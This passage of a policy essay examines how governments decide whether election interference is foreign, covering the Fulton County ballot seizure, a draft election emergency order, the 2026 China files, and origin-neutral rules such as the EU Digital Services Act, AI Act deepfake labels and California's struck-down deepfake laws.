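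The county sued to get its records back, but on 6 May Judge Boulee, a Trump appointee, refused to order their return. He wrote that the seizure was "certainly not perfect" (AJC, 2026, *Judge denies Fulton's request to return 2020 ballots seized in FBI raid*) and was concerned that the affidavit's passing reference to the recount totals was misleading. He did not find that these flaws amounted to "callous disregard" for the county's rights, according to KSL's *Trump administration can keep 2020 election ballots seized from Georgia, judge rules*. He added that the outcome might have been different if the FBI had intervened during an active election (Washington Examiner, 2026, *Judge denies Fulton County bid to retrieve 2020 ballots seized by FBI*).

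The records may still spread further. On 24 November a state judge ordered the county to give unredacted copies to Georgia's Republican-controlled State Election Board, and the county appealed (Groves, 2026, *Judge orders Fulton County to give 2020 records to State Election Board*). A judge halted the handover hours before it was due, according to Raw Story's *Last-minute twist yanks FBI-seized ballots from Trump allies' grasp* (2026).

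### Does "other" malign influence include Americans?

The word "other" in Gabbard's letter matters because section 3059 covers only efforts backed by a foreign government and does not contain the phrase "other malign influence".

Her best argument comes from a different part of the National Security Act, which puts the director in charge of "national intelligence". That can include information gathered inside the United States about threats to its people or any other matter bearing on homeland security. Read alone, that definition could cover almost anything about elections.

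But the act also defines "intelligence" as foreign intelligence and counterintelligence, and ties both to foreign governments, organisations or persons, or to international terrorism. Reading "other" as "other foreign actors" fits both definitions. Under that reading, the director could study a Hezbollah operation that falls outside section 3059, or a foreign company working for profit, but not a Georgia clerk who lost some ballot images.

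Gabbard also wrote that she oversees the FBI's intelligence and counterintelligence divisions. That is true, but an agent from a public corruption squad wrote the affidavit, and her oversight of the bureau's intelligence work does not extend to every criminal case the bureau opens.

A defender could reply that nobody can know whether foreigners tampered with an election without looking. Gabbard made a version of this argument in her February letter, writing that the government had to find out whether there had been "foreign or other malign interference". The CIA's Operation CHAOS began with the same reasoning. A sensible limit would require some specific evidence of a foreign link before an intelligence official becomes involved. Gabbard cited intelligence that electronic voting systems "have been vulnerable to exploitation", but that is true of machines all over the country and did not explain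 why she was in Fulton.

### An emergency order that nobody signed

In late February 2026 the *Washington Post* reported that activists who claimed to be working with the White House were circulating a draft executive order on elections. The 17-page draft had been in circulation since April 2025. *In Case of Emergency* (Bower and Roberts, 2026) traced it to a network of people who dispute the 2020 election result, including Peter Ticktin, a Florida lawyer who has known Trump since school and had emailed him the draft.

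The draft proposed declaring a national emergency over foreign interference and then changing how Americans vote. Voters would have to register again, in person, with proof of citizenship. Only people with a medical, travel or legal reason could vote by mail, and officials would count every ballot by hand in public. These rules would apply to citizens and county officials, although the emergency was supposed to be about foreign governments.

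Its legal theory had three steps:

1. Executive Order 13848 of 2018 already declares an emergency over foreign interference. The draft told the Director of National Intelligence to revise the threat assessment made under it.
2. The revised assessment would support a new emergency under the National Emergencies Act.
3. The emergency would release powers in other laws, chiefly the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), on which the 2018 order rests.

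Some supporters thought the last step was unnecessary. Ticktin told PBS News that a president may "take charge in an emergency" when a foreign country is invading "surreptitiously" (Landers, 2026, *Trump says he's not mulling a draft executive order to seize control*). Tim Canova, a law professor who helped research the draft, told Bower and Roberts that it had reached the White House many months earlier.

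Bower and Roberts dispute each step of the theory. The Constitution lets the states, and Congress if it chooses, set the rules for congressional elections, but it gives the president no such power. The National Emergencies Act doesn't create powers either, because it requires a president to name the statute that grants each power he wants to use. IEEPA lets a president freeze or regulate assets in which foreigners have an interest, but American voting machines come mostly from companies that would not qualify. IEEPA also excludes postal communications that transfer nothing of value, which would seem to protect mail ballots.

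Two Supreme Court decisions strengthen the rebuttal. In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), six justices held that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs, although tariffs on foreign goods are much closer to the law's subject than ballots are. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills during the Korean War, because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him that power.

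Under these arguments, even if China had attacked the 2020 election, the president could sanction the attackers but could not require Ohioans to register again. The rebuttal is strong because nobody has to settle disputed intelligence to accept it.

It is less reassuring in practice, because an unlawful order can do harm before a judge blocks it. Bower and Roberts worried that officials in friendly states might obey voluntarily, or that federal agents might seize voting machines after a vote. In December 2020 activists brought Trump draft orders for federal forces to seize the machines, and in January 2026 he said he regretted not having them seized.

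Trump distanced himself from the 2026 draft. When asked on 27 February whether he was considering declaring an emergency over the midterms, he replied "Who told you that?" and said he was not. But two weeks earlier he had written that there would be voter identification at the midterms "whether approved by Congress or not!"

### The July address and the China files

On 16 July Trump gave a prime-time address alleging that China had interfered in the 2020 election and that American officials had covered it up. The White House published documents on four subjects:

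- weaknesses in election systems, including a CIA memo on Venezuela
- China's collection of data on American voters
- fraudulent voter registration forms in Michigan in 2020
- noncitizens on state voter rolls

Two of the four have no foreign principal. In Michigan, canvassers working for an American organisation had made up voter registration applications, and the state cancelled the flawed registrations before the election. Noncitizens on voter rolls are foreign nationals, but nobody has shown that a foreign government put them there. Presenting these files beside the Chinese ones made domestic complaints look like part of a foreign plot.

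The claim about China conflicts with a 2021 assessment by U.S. intelligence agencies. The agencies completed the classified version in January, while Trump was still president, and published a declassified one in March. They concluded that China had "considered but did not deploy influence efforts intended to change the outcome" of the presidential election, and found no sign that any foreign actor had tried to alter registrations, ballots or the count.

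In a minority view included in the assessment, dissenting analysts believed that Beijing preferred Trump's defeat and "took at least some steps" against him, mainly through social media and official statements. The July files added an alternative analysis along the same lines. But the dissenting analysts also had no information that China had tried to interfere with the election process, as Bower, Curlee and colleagues (2026) note in *Everything Trump's Election Speech Did Not Prove*.

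The new material does show that China acquired a great deal of voter data. The White House, in *Setting the Record Straight* (2026), put the number of Americans affected at 220 million. Some of the files came from data brokers or public websites, but according to a second White House (2026) fact sheet, the agencies had in 2022 identified one of the collectors as an actor that typically uses cyber operations to obtain non-public data. That identification is a fair reason to take the collection seriously.

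Collecting data differs from influencing voters, though. According to an April 2020 intelligence memo, Chinese officials used the data to analyse American public opinion. The White House objected that the Justice Department had indicted Iranian hackers over only 100,000 voter files. But prosecutors charged those Iranians with using the data to send voters threatening messages under a false American identity. That conduct fits the definitions in section 3059 and Executive Order 13848 far better than opinion research does. An origin test depends on what the actor did as well as whether the actor was foreign, and the July files provide much better evidence of who the actor was than of what the actor did.

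Bower, Curlee and colleagues also criticise the kind of evidence the White House released. Much of it appeared to be raw reporting, meaning single accounts that analysts had not yet checked against other sources. One CIA summary of reporting on China contained no analytic judgements, and the White House had blacked out its author and date. In a finished CIA analysis from July 2020, included in the same release, analysts wrote that "China does not currently intend to covertly interfere" in the election.

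The charge of a cover-up has a little more support. In 2021 an intelligence ombudsman, who reviews complaints about analysis, found that standards were inconsistent in 2020, that some managers resisted alternative views, and that pressure to politicise came "from above and below". Analysts had accused political appointees of exaggerating the threat from China, and appointees had accused analysts of playing it down. But most of the minority's conclusions reached the final assessment, which suggests a dispute over standards more than concealment.

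The White House later wrote that Trump "did not make a claim about past elections" and had been warning about current weaknesses. That is hard to reconcile with the account of his address in Axios' *Trump alleges vast conspiracy to commit and cover up election fraud* (2026). Trump used the allegations domestically, telling the intelligence agencies, the FBI and the Justice Department to investigate the officials who had supposedly hidden the files, with criminal charges possible. He also pressed Congress to pass the SAVE America Act, which would require proof of citizenship to register to vote.

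### What followed

On 31 August Trump extended the emergency declared in Executive Order 13848 for another year from 12 September. The timing alarmed some opponents. Roll Call's *Top Dems, voting groups gear up for potential midterm 'emergency'* (2026) appeared on the day the Federal Register published the notice. That day Herman (2026) also argued in *Despite President Trump's Claims of Foreign Election Interference* that the Constitution gives presidents no basis for using an emergency to displace state election rules.

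The renewal was routine. An emergency lapses after a year unless the president continues it, and Joe Biden had extended this one every year. The White House's notice, *Continuation of the National Emergency with Respect to Foreign Interference* (2026), names no country and adds nothing to officials' existing power to sanction foreigners. It refers to people located at least substantially outside the United States who hack election systems or covertly spread propaganda and disinformation.

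Trump does not appear to have signed an emergency order on elections before the vote on 3 November. He had tried to change election rules through two ordinary executive orders, and courts blocked much of both:

- On 24 June Judge Denise Casper permanently blocked his 2025 order requiring proof of citizenship, ruling that the president lacks authority to oversee elections (ABC News, 2026, *Judge permanently blocks Trump EO requiring proof of citizenship to vote*).
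- The next day Judge Indira Talwani ruled against a second order, which sought to create a federal voter list and limit mail ballots. She called those provisions "legally void" (Casey, Barrow and Hanna, 2026, *Federal judge halts Trump's election executive order*).

Trump won an early round in a parallel case in Washington in July (Talking Points Memo, 2026, *While One Challenge to Trump's Election Order Reaches SCOTUS*). In late August a judge again blocked the mail-ballot order (ABC News, 2026, *Judge again blocks Trump mail ballot executive order*). These rulings make an emergency order look weak, because the judges started from the premise that the president lacks power over elections. The judges did not decide what a court should do if a president claims a foreign attack has changed the situation.

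### Who decides, and who can check

American law has several ways of deciding that something is foreign, and they differ greatly in how many people can stop a bad claim.

| Action | Who decides there is a foreign link | Evidence required | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiretapping an American as a foreign agent | A judge, on the government's application | Probable cause | A higher surveillance court |
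| Warning the public, under the 2024 framework | Career analysts, then agency heads | Credible intelligence | Congress, usually afterwards |
| Sanctions under Executive Order 13848 | The Treasury, with other departments | Evidence about a named person or body | A court, if the target sues |
| Declaring an emergency | The president | None that the law specifies | Congress, subject to a veto; the courts' role is unsettled |
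| Releasing files in an address | The president | None | Anyone, but only from what he releases |

The checks are strongest on actions against one person and weakest on claims that could affect every voter. Congress can end an emergency by joint resolution, but overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. Bower and Roberts note that courts have not resolved whether a president must prove that an emergency exists. The judges in June used a more dependable protection when they asked whether any law grants the power and left aside the claim of foreign interference.

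Analysts inside the agencies can also check such claims, but they can lose their jobs for it. In May 2025 Gabbard dismissed two senior analysts after an assessment of Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan gang, had undermined the administration's position in court. Trump had invoked a wartime law to deport alleged members, and his power to do so depended on his claim that Venezuela's government directed the gang. The assessment found that it probably did not. In late June 2026, a few weeks before the July address, the intelligence director's office removed at least 21 senior analysts, including its senior analysts for China and Russia, according to Bower, Curlee and colleagues.

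An official can also gain by staying silent. Senators Warner and Alex Padilla asked for briefings on current foreign threats in September 2025 and February 2026, but by June had obtained only a session for some Senate staff (U.S. Senate, 2026, *Letter to ODNI DOJ FBI DHS and NSA re Election Security Briefings*). That autumn the agencies told Congress in secret about a Russian campaign against the Democrats but issued no public warning. By then the administration had published files on a six-year-old Chinese effort, which the agencies had judged was not an attempt to change the election result. The administration may have had good reasons for each decision, but both suited the president's party.

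One remedy would be to apply the same procedure whichever party the finding helps. Career analysts would assess the evidence first, and any public claim of foreign interference would have to include their confidence level and any dissent. Congress could also require a court to approve any domestic measure that depends on the claim. A president could still make accusations in a speech, but the speech alone would not authorize any such measure.

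A pretext could still most easily begin in the director's office, since the activists' draft relied on the director to rewrite the threat assessment. Gabbard resigned in May 2026, and Bill Pulte took over in June while members of both parties questioned his qualifications (Reed, 2026, *Pulte takes over as acting DNI as bipartisan lawmakers question his qualifications*). The office must soon give its judgement on the midterms under Executive Order 13848, which does not require anyone outside the executive branch to review that judgement.

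## Rules that do not depend on origin

An official gains nothing by calling an operation foreign if the rule applies to everyone. Several governments have passed such rules, aimed at deceptive conduct, careless platforms, unlabelled AI content or fake videos of candidates. These rules cover some people an origin test would miss, but the contractor who made the ballot video could get round most of them.

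### Laws against fake accounts

Meta bans coordinated inauthentic behavior under a company policy that it could drop at any time, whereas a law would bind every platform, or the people running the campaigns.

Since 2019, California has prohibited anyone from using a bot to mislead people in the state about the bot's artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote. The law defines a bot as an account that is almost entirely automated. It would not apply if an employee of the contractor posted the ballot video by hand.

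A French law of December 2018 comes closer. In the three months before a national election, a candidate, party or prosecutor can ask a judge to stop the spread of false claims that could distort the vote, and the judge must rule within 48 hours. The law covers only claims spread deliberately, on a massive scale and by artificial or automated means. Viginum's criteria are worded similarly but also require foreign involvement.

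The law is hard to use against ordinary political exaggeration. In May 2019 two Communist politicians invoked it against a tweet in which the interior minister, Christophe Castaner, said protesters had attacked a Paris hospital. The court rejected their request, partly because the tweet distorted real events and nobody had spread it artificially. The ballot video would be a stronger case, since the event it shows never happened. But once an influencer's followers share it because they believe it, much of the spread is no longer artificial.

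American telephone law has such a rule, and regulators can enforce it when investigators find the culprit. In January 2024 thousands of New Hampshire voters received a call in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice discouraged them from voting in the primary. The Federal Communications Commission fined Steve Kramer, the American consultant behind the call, $6 million for falsifying the caller's number. The agency didn't have to determine whether the call was foreign. A state jury later acquitted Kramer of criminal charges.

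Clarke suggests a law requiring platforms and internet providers to take "due care" to identify fake personas, with fines for flagrant disregard. He expects a constitutional fight. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court sent cases over Florida and Texas rules on content moderation back to lower courts, though the majority wrote that the First Amendment protects a platform's choices about what to show in its main feed. Clarke mistakenly writes that the Court unanimously found the rules unconstitutional.

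Users also have some right to speak anonymously. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court protected a woman who had handed out unsigned leaflets against a school tax. A law against fake accounts would therefore have to distinguish between hiding one's name and inventing another person, but someone who posts as "Worried Texas Mom" may be doing either.

Even a well-drafted law is hard to apply to operators who hire real people. The African freelancers and Moldovan recruits who worked for Russian-linked networks had real identities. If platforms demanded identity documents, the contractor could pay an American to post the ballot video.

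### Making platforms answer for risks to elections

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce the risks that their design and use create. These risks include "actual or foreseeable negative effects on civic discourse and electoral processes" (EU Law Analysis, 2025). According to eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act*, the duty extends to coordinated inauthentic behaviour. Companies must consider this behaviour whether the accounts are foreign or domestic.

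Suppose the ballot video showed a polling station in Spain. The European Commission, which enforces these duties, would ask whether the platform had foreseen fake videos about vote counting, prepared a response before polling day, and limited the risk that its recommendation system would show such a video to millions of people. The Commission could not fine the platform merely because the video appeared on it.

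The most relevant case concerns Romania's annulled presidential election. The Commission opened proceedings against TikTok in December 2024, after Romanian authorities sent the Commission classified documents alleging large disinformation campaigns amplified by bots. On 8 October 2026, a spokesman said the Commission was still asking TikTok for extensive information and evidence, according to DailyBusiness.ro's *Comisia Europeană anchetează TikTok în contextul alegerilor din România* (2026). TikTok says that in 2024 it removed six covert networks aimed specifically at Romanians.

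Evidence that a Romanian party had paid for part of the campaign matters much less in this case, because TikTok had the same duty whether the money came from Romania or Russia. But Romania elected a new president in May 2025, so even a finding against TikTok would come too late for the voters concerned.

The Commission has moved faster on simpler breaches. In December 2025 it issued its first DSA fine, €120 million against X, for a paid blue checkmark that misled users about who was verified, an advertising archive that researchers could not use reliably, and obstacles to researchers' access to data (Pingen, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*, 2026). *European Commission imposes first fine under the DSA* (2025), from the Polish regulator UKE, notes that the law doesn't oblige platforms to verify users. X was at fault for suggesting that it had verified them. In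 July 2026 the EU accepted corrective measures that X had proposed (Boursorama, *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025*, 2026).

On 3 December 2026 the European Commission came closer to requiring platforms to find fake accounts. *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) faults Meta for failing to put in place measures to detect fake accounts that post scam advertisements in bulk. Some of these advertisements use AI to impersonate public figures. The Commission suggests that Meta verify advertisers, which would also give investigators of influence operations better evidence of who paid. Meta can still contest the findings.

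National enforcement is uneven. A quarter of the false claims that fact-checkers debunked around Spain's general election of 29 November alleged fraud, according to EU DisinfoLab's *Disinfo Update* (2026), yet Spain's DSA regulator lacked the powers to press platforms to act. An agency with a foreign-only mandate could have done nothing about the Spaniards who made such claims. The DSA covered the platforms that carried the claims, but that made little difference during the campaign.

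The duty's breadth is another problem. "Negative effects on civic discourse" could describe a great deal of lawful political speech, so a company that fears a fine may remove too much. Brazil's electoral court intervened more directly during the 2026 presidential runoff, according to an earlier EU DisinfoLab *Disinfo Update* (2026). It ordered Meta not to limit the reach of candidates' posts without justification and ruled that algorithms may not recommend candidates. Such rulings give a court considerable power over what voters see during a campaign, even if it treats every speaker alike.

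### Labels on AI content

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires two kinds of label. Companies that provide AI generators must mark the output in a way that software can detect. People and organisations that use AI professionally must visibly disclose deepfakes, and must disclose AI-written text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gave generators already on the market by August until 2 December to comply with the marking rule.

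The law defines a deepfake as AI-made or altered images, audio or video that resemble existing people, places or events and would falsely seem authentic. The ballot video would qualify even if its poll workers were invented. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), it is enough that the people or events could plausibly exist. The guidelines are not binding, but they also resolve several questions about who must label the video:

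- The contractor must, even from outside the EU, if it foresees that people in the EU will see the video. Posting it on the open internet counts.
- The government that paid probably need not, if it left the contractor to decide whether and how to use AI.
- The influencer need not, because sharing a video is not using an AI system.
- A private citizen who makes a similar video and posts it for purely personal reasons is exempt.

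The last exemption protects ordinary users, but the contractor could obviously abuse it by posing as a private citizen. The video would then seem exempt, so a missing label wouldn't reveal a breach. To detect one, a regulator would have to learn who made the video and whether they did so professionally, which may be as hard as learning which country they were in.

Labels also can't help an agency that needs proof of foreign origin. The marking rule concerns how content was made, "not … who created the content", and the Commission advises that marking systems not process information about the creator.

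The contractor can also avoid the mark by downloading a model, whose developer may have no marking duty if it publishes only the model and not a finished application. The Commission "strongly" encourages platforms to preserve marks, but the AI Act doesn't require it. From January 2027, a California law signed in October 2025 would bar large platforms from knowingly removing provenance records. Neither approach helps if the file never had a mark.

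Text has a different loophole, because a publisher need not label an AI-written article if a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility. This exemption suits newspapers, but the owner of a fake news site can also claim to employ an editor. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) introduces practical steps for companies, but the code is voluntary, and an operator who wants to deceive has no reason to sign it.

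The guidelines come closest to revealing a principal in requiring AI agents to disclose that they are artificial and on whose behalf they are acting. An automated account posing as a German voter would break this rule whether its principal was in Munich or Moscow. Compliance depends on whoever builds the agent, so the rule will mostly affect commercial products that covert operators use.

### Who may sponsor a political advertisement

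The EU's regulation on political advertising, which took full effect on 10 October 2025, requires each advertisement to name its sponsor and, where relevant, whoever ultimately controls the sponsor. It also requires a notice with details such as the amount spent. The same duties apply to a local party and a foreign company.

In the last three months before an election or referendum, the regulation brings the origin test back. During that period only three kinds of sponsor may buy advertising services connected with the vote:

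- EU citizens
- other nationals who live permanently in the EU and have the right to vote in that election
- organisations established in the EU that no outside person or company ultimately owns or controls

The restriction resembles the American ban upheld in *Bluman*, but it covers more than explicit appeals to vote. It relies heavily on sponsors' declarations about themselves. RT would have declared whatever was necessary in the name of its invented banker, and someone would still have had to trace the money through three countries to prove the declaration false.

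The ballot video may count as political advertising, because a government paid the contractor to make and spread it. But nobody bought an advertisement from the platform, so the platform had no sponsor to ask. Google and Meta stopped selling political advertisements in the EU before the rules took effect, saying that the requirements were unworkable or legally uncertain. European campaigns lost a legitimate way to reach voters, while covert operators could still post for free.

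### Deepfake laws in American courts

More than two dozen American states have passed laws on deepfakes in elections. Most require a disclosure, and a few ban certain content. The laws apply to anyone, so a prosecutor or candidate doesn't have to show a foreign link, but courts therefore review them as restrictions on Americans' speech.

The best-known case comes from California. In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos as "Mr Reagan", posted a parody campaign advertisement in which an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice mocked her record. Elon Musk shared it without saying it was a parody. On 17 September Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills, and Kohls sued the same day.

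California's AB 2839 prohibited any "person, committee, or other entity" (quoted in Ballotpedia's *AI deepfake policy in California*) from knowingly and maliciously distributing certain deceptive election content. It applied for 120 days before an election and, in some cases, for 60 days afterwards. AB 2655 required large platforms to remove candidate deepfakes that users reported near an election.

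AB 2839 would have fit the ballot video well if the video had shown a California polling place, because the law covered fake depictions of election officials and ballots as well as candidates. The contractor knew the video was false and so acted with malice as the law defined it. The influencer believed it was real, which would have been a defence unless the influencer had recklessly ignored signs that it was fake.

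Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California suspended most of AB 2839 within weeks, in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024). He held that California had not used the least restrictive means of protecting elections, since people could answer false speech with true speech. In August 2025 he struck down AB 2655 because Section 230, a federal law, protects platforms from liability for what users post (Bloomberg Government, *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge*, 2025). Later that month, *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025) permanently ended AB 2839's restrictions because they violated free speech rights.

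California appealed the AB 2655 decision in September 2025, and the two sides filed their main briefs in January and March 2026, according to *Kohls v. Bonta*, a case history by the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, which represents Kohls. Civil-liberties groups have taken different sides over the two laws. The *Brief of Amicus Curiae the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2025) supported California on AB 2839, and the *Brief of Amici Curiae Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression and TechFreedom* (2026) opposed the state in the AB 2655 appeal.

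Kohls also sued over a Minnesota law that makes it a crime to spread certain deepfakes intended to influence an election. In January 2025 a judge declined to suspend the law, finding that it did not cover Kohls's labelled parodies and that his fellow plaintiff, the state legislator Mary Franson, had waited too long to ask. The decision did not settle whether the law is constitutional, so it gives other states little reassurance.

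The California rulings show why American legislators keep returning to an origin test. A ban that covers everyone must survive the scrutiny that protects Kohls, while a ban limited to foreign operatives abroad would be easier to defend because they have no First Amendment rights. Dropping the origin test may therefore make an American rule more useful against the ballot video but less likely to survive in court. A narrower law about false voting dates or places would probably fare better than one about deceptive depictions of candidates, but it would not cover the ballot video.

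### Separating detection from coercion

A split design would keep the origin test for sanctions, surveillance and public accusations against another state, but drop it for detection. Nobody would have to prove that an operation was foreign before looking at its public posts.

Parts of this design already have supporters. Justice Hogue's proposed Canadian monitoring body would have no origin test, though the intelligence service would keep the one it has. Clarke proposes that the US government watch hostile powers' networks abroad and tell platforms about personas that seem fake. A platform could then hide such an account from Americans until its owner proved to the company, "not to the government", that the account was legitimate.

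Clarke also suggests that platforms sponsor a voluntary body to review government requests to block or label posts. He wants any sanctions to target "the state sponsor, not the witting or unwitting citizen". A fuller version, combining these ideas with protections from existing law, might divide the work like this:

| Action | Proof of foreign direction? | Evidence needed | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
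| Say that a video is fake | No | Facts about the event | Press and public |
| Study how accounts spread it | No | Public posts, without files on named citizens | Independent inspector |
| Remove fake accounts | No | Signs that the accounts are false | Appeal to the company, then an outside body |
| Tell the public that a state is responsible | Yes | A stated level of confidence, with any dissent | Review panel |
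| Freeze assets | Yes | Strong evidence about a named foreigner | Court, if the target sues |
| Wiretap a resident or bring charges | Yes, if the power or offence depends on it | Probable cause for a wiretap; proof beyond reasonable doubt for a conviction | Judge or jury |

Officials could express confidence in degrees, as the EU's exposure matrix does, and apply the threshold formula separately to each action. In the case of the ballot video, county officials would say at once that the ballots were fake. Analysts would then find that the account was new and that several others had posted the video within minutes, and the platform could remove them all without knowing who ran them. If technical evidence later pointed to the contractor, the agencies could start looking for the government that had paid. The influencer would see a correction and never become a target.

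In Canada in 2021, a body whose mandate did not depend on whether content was foreign or domestic could have reported what was false in the posts about Kenny Chiu's bill, and how the posts spread, without establishing who had directed them. It would still have risked appearing partisan.

The design has weaknesses. Staff who find something suspicious will want to pass it to an agency with more power, and if they are free to do so, the separation has no practical effect. The law would have to forbid them from passing on information about residents without specific evidence of a crime or foreign direction. Clarke's review body would also depend on the companies whose decisions it reviewed. And if the contractor hides well enough, investigators may never learn which government paid, so they could not use the powers that require proof.

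Clarke himself weakens the separation by proposing weekly White House briefings that name American officials, especially members of Congress, who repeat Russian or Chinese disinformation. A senator who sincerely repeats a false story is a domestic amplifier. A president could use such briefings to associate any opponent with Russia, and an outside panel would have little chance of preventing it.

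### The case for keeping foreign-only mandates

A government office that studies every deceptive campaign, wherever it comes from, will study its own citizens' politics. Being watched can harm people even if nobody is ever punished. The Court in *Lamont* imagined teachers who would be wary of asking for foreign magazines, and people may be just as wary of joining a campaign that a government office has classed as suspicious.

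Courts offer little help to people whom the government has only monitored. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), people whose lawful political activity the US Army had monitored said that the program deterred them from speaking. The Supreme Court dismissed their case, 5–4, because they had not shown a specific harm or the threat of one. *Murthy* created a similar obstacle for people who believe that officials caused a platform to remove their posts. If citizens usually can't sue over monitoring, a clear limit on what the office may examine protects them far better than a promise that it will behave well.

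Rules about conduct are also less neutral than they sound. Tenants who use the same template to write to a minister are coordinating. Activists use false names when they fear their employers, and volunteers may run several accounts. So an official who dislikes a movement can find signs of manipulation in almost any successful campaign. "Foreign" is hard to prove, but it has a meaning that a judge can test, and most citizens can be confident that it doesn't describe them.

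Once a national monitoring office exists, later governments inherit it. The Church Committee found that programs with narrow aims kept widening. Clarke favours stronger action but warns that politically motivated regulators could abuse a power to block posts. The office's benefit may be small compared with these risks. Viginum judged that the operations it found in the 2026 municipal elections had little visibility, and officials in Pennsylvania exposed the Bucks County video without a national monitoring office. A country can reasonably decide to tolerate some foreign lies to avoid giving its government a reason to watch domestic debate.

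Supporters of a split design can reply that foreign-only mandates haven't prevented such monitoring, as Operation CHAOS showed. Clarke, who joined the protests against the Vietnam War as a teenager, writes that the movement's popularity "owed nothing to any foreign hand". Viginum also has to examine operations that may turn out to be French, and AI is increasing the number of cases in which examination doesn't establish whether an operation is foreign.

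On this view, limits on what an office may do protect citizens better than limits on whose posts it may study. An office could be limited to reading public posts, barred from keeping files on named residents, required to delete its data by a deadline and given no power to order removals. Much of the work need not be done by government. Canadian universities already do some of it, and the DSA requires large platforms to give qualified researchers access to data. By fining X, the EU has shown that it will enforce that duty.

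The reply is persuasive for universities and for a public office that can only read, analyse and publish. It doesn't justify removing the origin test from an intelligence service, which can combine a citizen's public posts with secret records without having to tell the citizen. Promises about data aren't enough either, because the more a public office knows, the more valuable it is to the police or a president. Viginum's rules are a useful model, but the service has existed only since 2021, and abuses like those the Church Committee uncovered can stay hidden for decades.
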